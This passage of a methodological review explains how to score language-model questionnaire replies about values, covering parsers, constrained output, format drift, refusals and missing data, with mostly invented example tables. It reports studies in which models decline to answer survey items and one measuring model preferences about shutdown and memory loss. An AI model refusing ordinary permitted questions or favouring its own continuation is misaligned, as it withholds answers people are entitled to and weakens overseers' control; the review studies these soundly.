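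If a forward item and its opposite appear in the same conversation, this influence can distort the estimates of both the bias and the trait. If agreeing with the forward item makes the model more likely to agree with whatever statement comes next, R rises, so the bias looks larger and the trait weaker. If agreeing makes the model more likely to reject the opposite, R falls, and the trait looks stronger than it would if the two items were asked separately.

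Asking the two items in one order in half the runs and in the reverse order in the other half shows whether this is happening. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) uses this design and keeps the first answer in the conversation for the second question. For measuring values under load, putting each item in its own copy of the session is safer.

Separate copies still contain the model's earlier answers from the host task. A model that has been reviewing code may have rejected 40 changes in a row before the questionnaire begins. *AMEL* (2026) measured how a run of earlier verdicts affects the next one in code review, content moderation and judgments about meals. The most common answer changed in 15.3% of all combinations of model, item and context, and in 29% of those in code review. Earlier "no" verdicts pulled the next answer toward "no", but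 earlier "yes" verdicts had no comparable effect in the other direction.

If the same pull affects answers on a rating scale, a host task full of rejections would lower both F and R. A scale with only forward items would then make the model look less willing to accept correction, while a balanced scale would show a more negative bias and an unchanged trait. To test this, the researcher could run the same host task with material that leads the model to approve most changes, and see whether F and R still fall.

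## How should a free-text reply be turned into a scale answer?

A *parser* is the program or judge model that turns a reply into a scale answer. It can miss an answer in the reply or record one that isn't there. The second mistake is harder to notice, because the result is an ordinary number between 1 and 5.

### Eight format failures

A *format failure* is a reply that contains no valid scale answer under rules the researcher set in advance. The table gives an invented example of each common kind. Each example replies to the probe about accepting correction, asked during the proofreading task and answered on the usual 1-to-5 scale. The last column shows what a script records if it takes the first digit in the reply.

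| Failure | Reply | First digit |
|---|---|---|
| No number | "I'd welcome it." | None |
| Off-scale number | "10" | 1 |
| Two answers | "4. On reflection, 5." | 4 |
| Range or midpoint | "4 to 5" | 4 |
| Scale copied out | "1 2 3 4 5" | 1 |
| Host-task output | "3.2: change 'recieve' to 'receive'." | 3 |
| Reversed scale | "1, because I completely agree." | 1 |
| Cut-off reply | "Setting aside the 14 errors I have found so far, I" | 1 |

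The script leaves only the first reply blank. It stores the other seven as valid answers with an average of 2.1, although every reply that expresses an attitude is favourable.

A stricter rule accepts a reply only if it consists entirely of one permitted answer, optionally followed by that answer's label, as in "5 (strongly agree)". All eight replies fail this rule. The wrong answers are then recorded as missing, which the researcher can at least count. But no rule of this kind detects when a model reads the scale backwards and replies with just "1".

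A model can read the scale backwards on many questions and still give readable replies. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* simulated the European Social Survey. In one condition, a small Qwen model gave unreadable replies to only 0.07% of the questions, yet on 11 of the 42 questions it ranked the 30 countries roughly in reverse. Ten of the 11 had scales that ran against the direction of the question. For example, low numbers meant agreement that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, but the prompt gave only the range 1–5. In a further experiment with 22 of the questions, naming both ends of the scale in words stopped the model from ranking countries backwards.

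Tests with known right answers show the same difference between missing and misread answers. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) asked 36 models to end each reply with "Final answer:" and their answer, then used a script to extract and mark it. On multiple-choice questions, the script understated the accuracy of Qwen3 32B by 23.8 percentage points. Only 0.5 of those points came from unreadable replies, and the rest came from answers that the script extracted but marked wrongly. On maths problems, it understated the accuracy of Llama 3 70B by 30.4 points, of which 29.0 came from unreadable replies. A researcher who checked only the share of readable replies would have noticed the problem with Llama 3 70B but missed the one with Qwen3 32B.

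### What the unreadable replies contained

The European Social Survey simulation also includes a detailed breakdown of format failures for the Llama model whose share of readable answers fell from 99.99% to 77.28% when the prompts switched from the first person to the third. The parser rejected any reply whose first number was not on the scale.

| Third-person replies | Share of 863,100 |
|---|---|
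| Readable answer | 77.28% |
| Off-scale number, up to 1,000 | 5.75% |
| Number above 1,000 | 8.25% |
| No digit at all | 8.71% |

The first-person condition had just 64 unreadable replies, nearly all of them midpoints between two whole numbers. A rule that takes the first digit would have rounded these down, and the recorded scores would not have shown it.

Some scripts move an off-scale number to the nearest end of the scale. That would have been a bad choice here, because 93.5% of the off-scale numbers were above the top and would have become the highest possible answer.

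Few of the rejected values came from the description of the person, since only 2.33% matched a number in it, compared with 0.94% when the researcher paired replies with descriptions at random. A host task may contain far more numbers to copy, such as line numbers, dates and error counts, so this error could be more common in a long session.

About 23% of the rejected replies did contain a number on the scale, often after a junk number. The researcher therefore tried four other rules:

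- take the last number
- take the number after an answer marker
- take the only on-scale number, if there is exactly one
- take the first on-scale number anywhere in the reply

None of them changed the median correlation between simulated and real country averages by more than 0.013. This is reassuring for a study of correlations, but a correlation stays the same if every simulated average falls by half a point. A study of value shifts depends on the size of the averages, so it needs to repeat this comparison using the averages.

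The results depended more on which questions lost replies than on which rule the researcher used to read them. Most of the lost replies were to questions with wide scales such as 0–10, where the simulation otherwise worked best. The overall share of readable replies would not have shown this pattern. When the researcher kept only the questions with more than 80% readable replies, the median correlation dropped from 0.17 to about zero.

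### Reading the answer from token probabilities

A researcher can get an answer without generating a reply by comparing the next-token probabilities of the permitted digits and recording the most probable one. But that digit represents the model's answer only if the model would start its reply with a digit.

In older models, the option most likely to come first in a reply often differed from the answer the full reply gave. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the two using 414 opinion questions and six models. The two answers differed 66.2% of the time for Llama 2 7B and 13.3% for Llama 2 70B. Some replies opened with a word such as "Sure", and others were refusals.

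Wang and colleagues also tried a prompt with a sample question whose answer was "C". C was then Llama 2 70B's most probable first token about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly over the options. The mismatch rates describe older models, but the sample-answer problem is still worth guarding against. In a proofreading session, for example, "1" may be a probable next token because the model has been writing numbered lists.

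### What constrained output hides

*Constrained output* means that the model can produce only the permitted answers. At each step, the software sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the rest. If p(k) is the original probability of digit k and V is the total probability of the five digits, the new probability is

q(k) = p(k)/V

The next table applies this to the probe about correction, with invented probabilities for the first token.

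| First token | Probe alone | Host task | Host task, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.020 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.003 | 0.075 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.002 | 0.05 |
| Anything else | 0.01 | 0.960 | 0 |

During the host task, the model has a 96% chance of writing something other than an answer, such as the next correction to the manual. When its output is constrained to a digit, its average answer is 2.05, compared with 4.96 when the probe is given alone under the same constraint. The researcher would see a fall of 2.9 points and no format failures in either condition, even though the model was barely responding to the probe during the host task.

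If the model's provider makes token probabilities available, the researcher can record V before applying the constraint. Here V falls from 0.99 to 0.04, which is a clear warning. Without those probabilities, the researcher can send the same probe to copies of the session, some with the constraint and some without. If many of the unconstrained replies contain no answer, the researcher needs further justification before treating the constrained answers as attitudes.

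A high V doesn't show that the model understood the item, because a model that answers 3 to every statement can have a V close to 1.

### How the methods compare

*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of these methods. It compares eight ways of getting an answer, using 32 million answers generated by ten open-weight models, two of them reasoning versions of others in the set. The models had to predict how particular Americans and Germans had answered four political surveys.

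Three of the eight used token probabilities, and three restricted the output to a fixed format. In the other two, the model wrote freely and then classified its own text. Restricting the model to one valid option raised accuracy on the three voting surveys by 0.15 to 0.24 compared with plain first-token probabilities. The accuracy measure runs from 0 to 1 and weights all answer options equally.

Only the fourth survey used a rating scale, so it is the closest to a typical probe. The table shows the change in accuracy on that survey compared with first-token probabilities. It also shows, across all four surveys, how consistent the answers from models with 32 to 70 billion parameters were when the options appeared in reverse order or with letters. For consistency, 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

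| Method | Change in accuracy, rating scale | Self-agreement |
|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | (baseline) | 0.27 |
| First token, valid options only | −0.032 | 0.53 |
| First token after "My answer is" | −0.021 | 0.32 |
| One valid option | +0.015 | 0.74 |
| Reasoning, then one valid option | +0.052 | 0.69 |
| Stated probability for each option | +0.011 | 0.60 |
| Free text, then one option | +0.037 | 0.76 |
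| Free text, then probabilities | +0.018 | 0.69 |

On the rating scale, choosing one valid option had no statistically significant advantage over the baseline. The two best methods let the model write something first, but free text took far more computing time. Models with built-in reasoning were not consistently better.

The accuracy column measures agreement with human survey answers, because the prompt told each model to take the role of a political scientist and predict responses. It doesn't measure which method best captures a model's own values, and Ahnert and colleagues note that their results may not carry over to studies of model alignment. The self-agreement column is more relevant because it doesn't require a right answer, but it also comes from models predicting other people's answers, without a host task.

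Having the model reason before it gives one valid option also helps in a study of load, because the researcher can see when the model has confused the probe with the manual, for example if its reasoning starts with the errors in chapter four. An answer constrained to a bare digit would hide this. But writing the reasoning first can change the answer, so both conditions need the same format.

### Free text with rules or a judge

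Free-text replies keep failures visible, but researchers have to decide how to score them. Liu, Maturi and colleagues (2024), in *The Generation Gap*, gave six models the World Values Survey and published their rules for handling odd replies. If a reply contained two different answers, they took the first. They gave empty answers and refusals the same missing-data code, and corrected some badly formatted replies by hand.

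Publishing the conversion rules lets other people question them. When a reply contains a correction, as in "4. On reflection, 5," taking the first number discards it. Giving empty answers and refusals the same code hides a difference that may matter later. Correcting replies by hand is risky if the person doing it knows which condition they came from.

Liu and colleagues also found that models sometimes answered questions they hadn't been asked. When several statements share one reply, an extra answer can shift all the later ones, so each answer should carry its item's number. Liu and colleagues requested JSON, a text format that pairs each value with a label. *QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025) describes free questionnaire software that can read JSON or pass replies to a judge model. In its tests with Llama 3.3 70B, asking 16 questions together took about 1 hour 35 minutes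 for the whole sample, while asking them separately took 3 hours 22 minutes. But when the questions are asked together, the researcher may lose 16 answers to a single broken reply.

A judge model can interpret replies that no simple rule anticipates, but it needs testing because a weak judge may be less accurate than a rule. Wang and colleagues labelled 2,070 replies by hand and compared several parsers. String matching was right 55% of the time. A small Mistral model was right 35% of the time with no examples and 72% with four. After training on about 1,000 of the labelled replies, it was right 99% of the time.

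Larger judges can do well without such training. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used one to decide whether answers matched a known solution, and it agreed with human annotators on 97.5% of 3,212 judgments. Rating-scale replies have no known solution, so judging them is harder. Huang's two judge models almost always agreed, but they only had to recognise which of two actions a reply favoured.

The reply "I'd welcome it" gives no degree of agreement, so a judge would have to choose between 4 and 5, and the number would come partly from the judge. It is safer for the judge to record a number only when the model gives one of the permitted numbers or labels as its answer, and to give all other replies separate codes, such as "no answer", "two answers" and "host-task output".

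The judge should see the statement, the scale and the reply, but not the rest of the session. A judge that reads the whole manual might make the same mistake as the model it is judging. Leaving out the session also makes it harder for the judge to tell which condition a reply came from, although a reply that mentions chapter four will still reveal it.

### Does the format survive a long task?

*Format drift* is a gradual departure from the requested answer format as a session goes on. Studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how well models follow instructions over many turns, in long contexts and alongside many other instructions. None measured how often rating-scale answers stayed readable, so their figures can only suggest where format drift might occur.

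The most relevant evidence comes from the coding sessions that Ding and colleagues copied. They tested four requests with different degrees of strictness:

| Requested format | Length compared with control | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| One word, yes or no | 1.0 times | Nothing |
| A fixed piece of JSON | 1.0 times | Nothing |
| One line with no introduction | 13.8 times | Much longer replies |
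| One sentence | 0.8 times | The content moved to the topic of the session |

A request for a single digit resembles those in the first two rows, which is encouraging. The last row is more worrying for a study of values, because the replies stayed short while their content changed, and a script that checked only length would have accepted them.

Other studies found that models follow instructions less reliably as a conversation goes on. In *SEQUOR* (2026), models had to follow constraints for 50 turns. Accuracy fell by up to 12% in the simpler versions and by more when new constraints were repeatedly added. *Drift No More?* (2025) includes an example in which Llama 3.1 8B broke a word limit on the second and third turns, while GPT-4.1 kept to it. After a reminder on the fourth turn, Llama followed the limit again. One example is weak evidence, but it suggests repeating the answer format beside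 every probe instead of stating it once at the start of the session.

A model can also restate a format correctly and still break it. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) describes a test for this, in which the model restates its constraints at the end and a judge checks whether its work followed them. The same test would suit questionnaires. If a model can repeat "reply with one number from 1 to 5" but writes a paragraph, reminding it of the rule may not help.

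The number of other instructions matters too. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave five models between 10 and 160 rules at once, such as word limits and required phrases. With 80 rules, no reply from any model followed them all. A model might still obey the one rule about the answer format nearly every time. If it followed each of 80 rules 95% of the time, independently of the others, fewer than 2% of its replies would follow all of them.

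With 160 rules, moving them from the system prompt to the user's message helped some of the models Eliav tested and hurt others, so a researcher should test where to put the format instruction for the model in question. Eliav also measured recall from contexts of up to 512,000 tokens. Near the limit of what a model could handle, the share of questions it refused to answer rose from 0% to between 79% and 90%. A parser that accepts only numbers would record these refusals as format failures.

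Length alone seems to be a poor guide to readability in shorter texts. In *Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models for Open Attribute-Value Extraction*, Neveditsin, Lingras and Mago (2025) had seven small models turn clinical notes into structured data. Longer notes led to slightly more unreadable output, with a correlation of only −0.08. After controlling for length, hospital discharge summaries still gave more readable output than nursing notes, probably because their layout was more regular. Another common failure was endless repetition of the same text, which raising the length limit would not fix.

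### A procedure for scoring replies

The researcher should set the rules for scoring replies before collecting the main data, using a small pilot that includes replies given during the host task, because rules written for the probe alone will miss failures that the host task causes. The prompt should name both ends of the scale and avoid a filled-in sample answer. If the host task uses numbered lists, asking for a distinctive form such as "RATING=4" makes it harder to mistake a list number for an answer.

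An exact-match rule can score every reply that consists of one permitted answer. The remaining replies go to a judge model, which either finds a clear answer or assigns a failure code. The same two stages apply in every condition.

Researchers need to save every raw reply, along with the prompt, the model version, the length limit and the reason generation stopped, which shows whether the reply was cut off or the model ended it. If they later find a fault in the parsing rules, they can correct it and score every reply again. The European Social Survey study could compare its parsing rules only because it had kept 11.3 million raw replies.

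People should then check a random sample of replies from each condition, without knowing which condition each reply came from. Most of the sample should be replies that the judge scored, since a person looking at a bare "3" can't tell whether it answers the item or refers to section 3 of the manual. Comprehension checks and reversed scales are better for finding those errors. The sample should still include a few exact matches, to check that the script stored them under the right item and scale direction. If the checkers find no errors in 100 replies, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%.

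The parser's error rates have to be separate for each condition, because it can work well in one and badly in another. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) found this in *Mind the Gap... or Not?* when they compared maths scores across languages. GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French. The parsing script treated a dot as a decimal point, so it read the French "2.000", meaning two thousand, as 2. Correcting the number format raised the French score by about ten points, and correcting the translated questions removed most of the remaining gap.

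A host task could create a false difference in the same way. The last table shows invented results for 5,000 replies in each condition.

| | Probe alone | During the host task |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matches | 4,800 | 3,500 |
| Scored by the judge | 180 | 1,200 |
| No valid answer | 20 | 300 |
| Judge's scores checked by hand | 150 | 150 |
| Errors in that sample | 1 | 15 |

During the host task, 10% of the checked scores are wrong, which suggests about 120 errors among the 1,200 replies that the judge scored. If the recorded answers are three points too low on average, these errors lower the average of the 4,700 scored replies by

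(120 × 3)/4,700 = 0.08 points

With the probe alone, the same calculation gives less than 0.001. If the recorded average fell by 0.1 points under load, scoring errors would explain most of the fall. The researcher should then have people read all 1,200 replies. This would probably take a few days and wouldn't require rerunning the experiment.

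## When is a refusal an answer, and when is it missing data?

A *refusal* is a readable reply in which the model declines to choose an answer. The model may have understood the probe, and its reason for declining can be informative even when it doesn't reveal the value being measured. Most scoring scripts nevertheless put refusals in the same category as cut-off sentences and stray corrections to the manual.

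The next table shows six invented ways a model proofreading the manual might fail to give a number in response to the probe about accepting correction from its developers.

| Reply | What it is evidence about | Does it inform the value score? |
|---|---|---|
| "As an AI, I have no personal opinions." | How the model describes itself | No, it informs a different construct |
| "There are good arguments on both sides." | Possibly a neutral position | Perhaps |
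| "I can't say without knowing what the correction is." | The model's judgment of the item | No, it informs a different construct |
| "I'm not able to discuss my values." | Which topics the model avoids | No, it informs a different construct |
| An empty reply with an error code from the provider | The provider's filtering software | No, it informs neither |
| "I'll come back to this after chapter six." | Which task the model puts first | No, it informs a different construct |

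A model can see good arguments on both sides and still lean toward accepting correction, so seeing both sides does not automatically count as a 3 on the scale.

A model that says it has no opinions could still accept every correction or none. A probe about conduct, such as "If my developers changed my instructions, I would follow the new ones", is harder to answer that way, but it measures something slightly different from a probe about opinions.

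A researcher can repeat a deferred question once the proofreading is finished, but the new answer can't replace the missing one, because the model is no longer doing the host task when it answers.

The right-hand column also depends on what the questionnaire measures. A study of political neutrality, for example, measures whether the model declines to take a side, so the same reply would count as an answer.

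### Real refusals are often mixed

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) sort such replies in the most detail, in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* They used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 statements and four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. When they showed ten models the options without insisting on a choice, four models never gave a valid answer, and the highest rate of valid answers from any model was 75.8%.

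Two of the researchers then read 100 of the invalid replies. In 95, the model said that it couldn't express an opinion. The models argued for both sides in 63 replies and for one side in 22, and refused to provide any answer in only six. In at least 80 replies, then, the model must have both disclaimed any opinion and argued for one or both sides. If a judge model has to give each of these replies a single code, it will record only one of the two behaviors. It is better to record separately whether the model disclaims having opinions and what else it does.

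Careful readers disagree about what counts as a refusal. The two annotators labelled each of the 100 replies as arguing for both sides, arguing for one, refusing, or doing none of these, and they disagreed on 18. In ten of those 18, one annotator chose "refusal" and the other didn't, while only six replies received that label in the end. A study of load therefore needs a written definition of refusal with examples. Without one, a change in how strictly the judge applies the label could look like an effect of the host task.

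The mix of replies can also vary with the question, and a single "no answer" rate would hide this. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) sorts replies from several models into categories that include refusal, avoidance and "reasonable pluralism", meaning a fair range of views. When asked for a political opinion, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave pluralistic replies 98% of the time and never refused. When asked about voting, it refused 5% of the time, avoided the question 18% of the time and gave pluralistic replies 7% of the time.

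### How three studies handled refusals

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, gave 28 models, all now old, 1,367 moral scenarios with two possible actions each. Some models declined to choose, so the researchers added a rule that answers must not begin with "As an AI language model" or "I cannot". This usually worked, but on the easy scenarios some small models repeated "I cannot" from the instructions and followed it with random text. A script that searched for this phrase would have counted these responses as refusals.

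Scherrer and colleagues reported refusals and invalid answers separately, which was good practice. On the scenarios with no obviously right action, invalid answers were around 1% for most models, while five models had relatively high refusal rates. The researchers left out invalid answers when calculating how likely a model was to choose each action. If a model gave no valid answer to one wording of a scenario, they entered 0.5, the same figure they would give a model that was equally likely to choose either action.

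This can make a firm preference look weaker. The researchers asked about each scenario in six forms. Suppose a model always chooses the same action in three of them and always refuses in the other three. Its score is

(3 × 1 + 3 × 0.5)/6 = 0.75

although it never once chose the other action.

In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025), Pires, Samson and colleagues asked 21 models to judge a person who had either helped or not helped someone else. The only permitted answers were "good" and "bad". The parser scored "neutral" as halfway between them and rejected any reply it couldn't read. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 2 13B and Phi-4 had high rates of unreadable replies, and the researchers looked at examples to find out why.

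Llama 2 13B had usually answered the question. It would call someone "bad" and then explain what a "good" person would have done, and the parser rejected replies containing both words. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had mostly declined to judge, for example because it had only "limited information". Phi-4 often said that the verdict depended on ethical perspective. Gemma 2 27B sometimes returned nothing, and the researchers couldn't tell whether ethical training was the cause. The error rate therefore combined clear answers, judgments about the question and unexplained empty replies.

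Pires and colleagues attribute Claude's refusals to ethical guidelines. The model's stated reason also deserves some weight, because Claude declined more often when the prompt left out the costs and benefits of helping. It also declined more often when the person had not helped. The refusals therefore removed more of some kinds of judgment than others, which can skew any average of the remaining answers.

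In the most recent of the three studies, *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) put 53 questions from the European Social Survey to ten commercial models, 20 times each. They checked their extraction rules by hand-labelling 127 replies, chosen only from those that were more than a single number. The rules were right for 97.6% of these replies. Most of the 127 were refusals or invalid answers, so this was a test on the difficult cases.

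The refusal rate ranged from 0.8% for Mistral Large to 20.8% for Claude Opus 4.7. To compare all ten models on the same questions, the researchers dropped eight questions that at least one model had refused all 20 times. Most of these dealt with controversial topics or particular institutions. Four were also among the questions people most often left unanswered. For example, 14.9% of people didn't place themselves on a left–right scale, and 13.2% didn't say how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment. The overlap suggests that some refusals depend as much on the question as on the model.

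Dropping the eight questions affected the models very differently:

| Model | Refusal rate, all questions | Refusal rate, 45 shared questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.2% | 4.1% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, high reasoning | 11.2% | 11.4% |

GPT-5.2's refusals were concentrated on a few topics, as were many of Claude's. Mistral Medium's were scattered, and it gave a valid answer all 20 times to only 17 of the 45 remaining questions. This looks more like a general difficulty with answering than an objection to certain topics. But Wightman and colleagues pool refusals with invalid answers in their results for each question, so the scattered failures could be refusals or invalid answers.

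### Should a model have to choose?

Researchers who force the model to choose an option get a number for every item, so they can compare models and conditions directly. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) uses a five-point agreement scale for this reason. It also adds open-ended questions, because the scale may encourage agreement and differs from how people normally use chatbots.

Röttger and colleagues argue against forcing models to pick an option. If a model takes a side only when a prompt insists, its choice is poor evidence of a view it holds by default. They found that ten of twelve earlier studies using the Political Compass Test had forced a choice, and some had described this as revealing a model's true leanings.

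Forcing also works unevenly. Mistral 7B v0.1 always complied with every forceful prompt. The Llama 2 models complied when told that they had to pick, but stopped complying when the prompt added that the user would otherwise lose their job. The two GPT-4 models hardly ever complied. A forced questionnaire can therefore compare only the models that comply more often. Within one model, a host task full of demands and deadlines might also change how well forcing works, but nobody has tested this.

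The same study found that forced answers may not carry over to ordinary writing. GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B mostly agreed with some statements in multiple-choice form but mostly disagreed with them when they had to write something like a blog post taking a clear stance. This happened for 19 of the 62 statements with GPT-3.5 and 23 with Mistral 7B. No statement moved from disagreement to agreement. The blog prompts also required the models to take a side, so the comparison shows the effect of the format, not of forcing alone. A tendency to agree with statements in questionnaires could explain part of the shift.

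In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) asked the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B to complete 84 open-ended sentences, such as "Abortion access in America should be...", and its replies were consistently balanced. Tam suggests that the left-wing lean in earlier studies may come from questionnaires that leave no room for balance. This is possible, but a model can write balanced summaries and still lean consistently one way when it has to decide something. Tam's evidence on this point also comes from one small model.

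In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) argue for forcing models to choose. They asked models questions that the prompt didn't give enough information to answer, such as whether a school should hire Mary or James to teach maths. They scored preference from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). On one set of stereotyped sentences, a 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.09 when it judged the options separately and 0.82 when it had to choose between them. The researchers presented the options in both orders, so a habit of picking the first one can't explain the difference.

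Adding a neutral option made definite choices less common, but those that remained were still heavily skewed. A high rate of neutral answers can therefore hide a consistent preference in the definite answers. The neutral answers don't necessarily reflect the same preference, since a model may give a definite answer only when it leans one way.

Much of this dispute depends on what the researcher wants to predict. If an employer will use a model to choose between applicants, a forced choice resembles the real decision, and a preference that appears only when the model has to choose can still do harm. A coding assistant can decline when its user asks for its views, so an experiment meant to predict its response should also let it decline.

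### What a "no answer" option costs

The middle of the scale is a poor substitute for a "no answer" option. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) cite research on people showing that a middle category can mean a moderate view, mixed feelings or a wish not to say. They let models reply freely and had another model sort the replies into four levels of agreement or "prefer not to answer". They analysed how often a model avoided the questions separately from how much it agreed when it did answer. The two ordinary models in their study, ChatGPT 3.5 and a small Llama, often avoided political questions instead of leaning to one side.

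Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, measured the benefits and drawbacks of offering such options. They had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract, and then choose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas. For each model, they ranked the values by each method and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. In some versions, the model could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends".

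| Where the model could give a neutral answer | Agreement between the two rankings |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | Varied widely (about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B) |
| Abstract comparisons only | Higher (about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B) |
| Abstract comparisons and dilemmas | Near zero or negative for many models |

Allowing neutral answers in the abstract comparisons seems to have removed choices that meant little, so the remaining choices predicted behaviour better. But when the models could also stay neutral in the dilemmas, many gave neutral answers too often to produce a usable ranking. In the abstract comparisons, models gave neutral answers between 48% and 100% of the time.

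A researcher who offers a "no answer" option needs more runs to collect the same number of scale answers. If the model declines 60% of the time, getting 100 scale answers takes about 250 runs, and if it always declines, more runs won't produce any. The option may also lead a model to decline when it would otherwise have given a considered answer.

For a study of load, a sensible compromise is to let the model decline in the main runs and require a number in a smaller set of separate copies. The main prompt could be "Answer from 1 to 5, or write NO ANSWER and give the reason in a few words." Researchers can use the reason to tell a deferral from a complaint about the item. Each version has to run in both conditions with the same wording.

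### Reporting refusals beside the score

The refusal rate belongs in the results as an outcome of its own, next to the value score and broken down by type. Suppose the researcher runs the probe 200 times in each condition and gets these invented results:

| | Probe alone | During the host task |
|---|---|---|
| Scale answers | 190 | 130 |
| Average of the scale answers | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| No personal opinions | 6 | 8 |
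| Merit on both sides | 2 | 2 |
| Too little information | 2 | 5 |
| Policy refusal | 0 | 5 |
| Deferral | 0 | 40 |
| Provider's block | 0 | 10 |

The refusal rate rises from 5% to 30%, excluding blocks, which come from the provider's software. This is a real effect of the host task, and it means a user who asks the question during the proofreading is much less likely to get an answer. Most of the rise consists of deferrals, so the most likely explanation is that the model was prioritizing the manual.

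A refusal is not a value shift, because it contains no answer to compare. But if the researcher had scored every missing answer as a 3, the average would have fallen from 4.71 to 4.17, and the model would have seemed less willing to accept correction even though it gave no lower answers.

The steady average of 4.8 doesn't prove that the model's values stayed the same either, since the 70 missing answers might have been lower than the rest. A hidden shift is less likely if the copies that required a number also have about the same average in both conditions. If their average falls from 4.8 to 4.2 during the host task while the average of the voluntary answers stays at 4.8, the change may lie in the runs where the model would have declined to answer if allowed. The researcher should read the replies from those runs before calling it a change in values.

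There is little direct evidence that load increases refusals. Eliav's models refused most questions near the limit of the context they could handle, but those questions tested recall. We don't know whether a long task also makes a model less willing to talk about its values, and researchers can't find out if they pool refusals with format failures.

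## How can missing answers be kept from looking like a change in values?

When an answer is missing, whether from a refusal or a format failure, the researcher must either leave it out of the average or fill in a value. Both choices assume something about the missing answer. If more answers are missing when the probe is given during the host task than when it is given alone, a wrong assumption can make the model's values appear to shift when they haven't, or hide a real shift.

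### Three kinds of missing answers

Statisticians sort missing answers by why they are missing. Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) set out the three standard categories in *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models*.

Answers are *missing completely at random* if every answer has the same chance of being lost. This happens, for instance, when a provider's server drops one reply in twenty regardless of the prompt or the answer. The remaining answers are a fair sample of the full set, so their average stays about right.

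Answers are *missing at random* if the chance of losing one depends on something the researcher has recorded, but not on the answer itself. Suppose the model writes a long preamble whenever the probe arrives during chapter six, and the length limit cuts off half of those replies before the answer. Chapter six is then underrepresented, but its remaining answers are typical of the lost ones, so the researcher can correct for the imbalance.

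Answers are *missing not at random* if their absence depends on what the answer would have been, in which case the missing answers can't be inferred from the remaining ones. For example, a model might give a 3 as a bare digit but write a long explanation before a 5, so that the length limit removes mostly fives.

A researcher can rule out the first category by showing that failures are more common in one condition, chapter or wording than in another. The recorded scores alone can't show whether the second or third category applies, because that depends on the missing answers.

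In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown and loss of memory, in five question formats, five times each. Of the 3,000 resulting scores, 158 (5.3%) were missing. Five models had no missing scores. Hermes, a version of Llama, lost 30.4% of its scores, largely because its replies hit the length limit, and Claude Opus 4.8, which refused 18.4% of the questions, lost 10.4%. The statistical method needed a score in every cell, so Hung dropped the three models with gaps. This removed 37.5% of the data, so the main results describe only the models that answered readily.

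Hung concludes that the answers were not missing at random, but the pattern only rules out complete randomness. The researcher knows which model each score belongs to, so the pattern doesn't show that Claude's missing answers would have differed from the ones it gave.

### One set of answers, four averages

Suppose a researcher asks a model the probe about accepting correction, 200 times on its own and 200 times during the proofreading task (the numbers are invented). On its own, the probe gets 100 fives and 100 threes, an average of 4.0. During proofreading, the model's intended answers are the same, but 50 of the fives and 10 of the threes are unreadable. The script therefore records 50 fives, 90 threes and 60 missing answers.

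| Treatment of the 60 gaps | Average during the host task | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 520/140 = 3.71 | −0.29 |
| Score them 3 | 700/200 = 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Score them 1 | 580/200 = 2.9 | −1.1 |
| Score them 0 | 520/200 = 2.6 | −1.4 |

Every row shows a fall, although no intended answer changed. Dropping the missing answers distorts the result least, but the fall of 0.29 would still be statistically significant in an ordinary test (p is about 0.008). Collecting more runs makes this worse because it reduces the margin of error around the same false result.

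Tests of ability normally score a missing answer as 0 or as the lowest answer, though doing this looks absurd in a questionnaire about values. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese medical licensing exams, counts every refusal and unreadable reply as wrong so that a model can't raise its accuracy by skipping hard questions. That works because a model that gives no answer has not given the right one. A questionnaire about values has no wrong answers, and a rating of 1 expresses an attitude just as any other rating does.

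Scoring refusals like ordinary answers can also reverse their meaning. For *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) collected 720 responses from three small models to prompts about American and North Korean people. One model, Llama 3.1 8B, produced all 154 confirmed refusals. In the first of two datasets, it refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. Dropping the refusals discarded this difference. Including them made the treatment of North Koreans look better, because a standard list of biased words found almost nothing in a polite refusal. By that measure, responses about North Koreans were 2.16 times as biased as those about Americans without the refusals, and 1.95 times as biased with them.

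### Worst-case bounds

The researcher can work out how much the missing answers could matter without guessing them. If all 60 were ones, the average during the host task would be (520 + 60)/200 = 2.9. If all were fives, it would be (520 + 300)/200 = 4.1. The average was 4.0 when the questionnaire was given alone, so the change is between −1.1 and +0.1.

These are *worst-case bounds*. They need no assumption about why the replies failed, and here they correctly include zero. Their width depends only on the scale and the share of missing answers:

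width = (highest answer − lowest answer) × (share missing alone + share missing under load)

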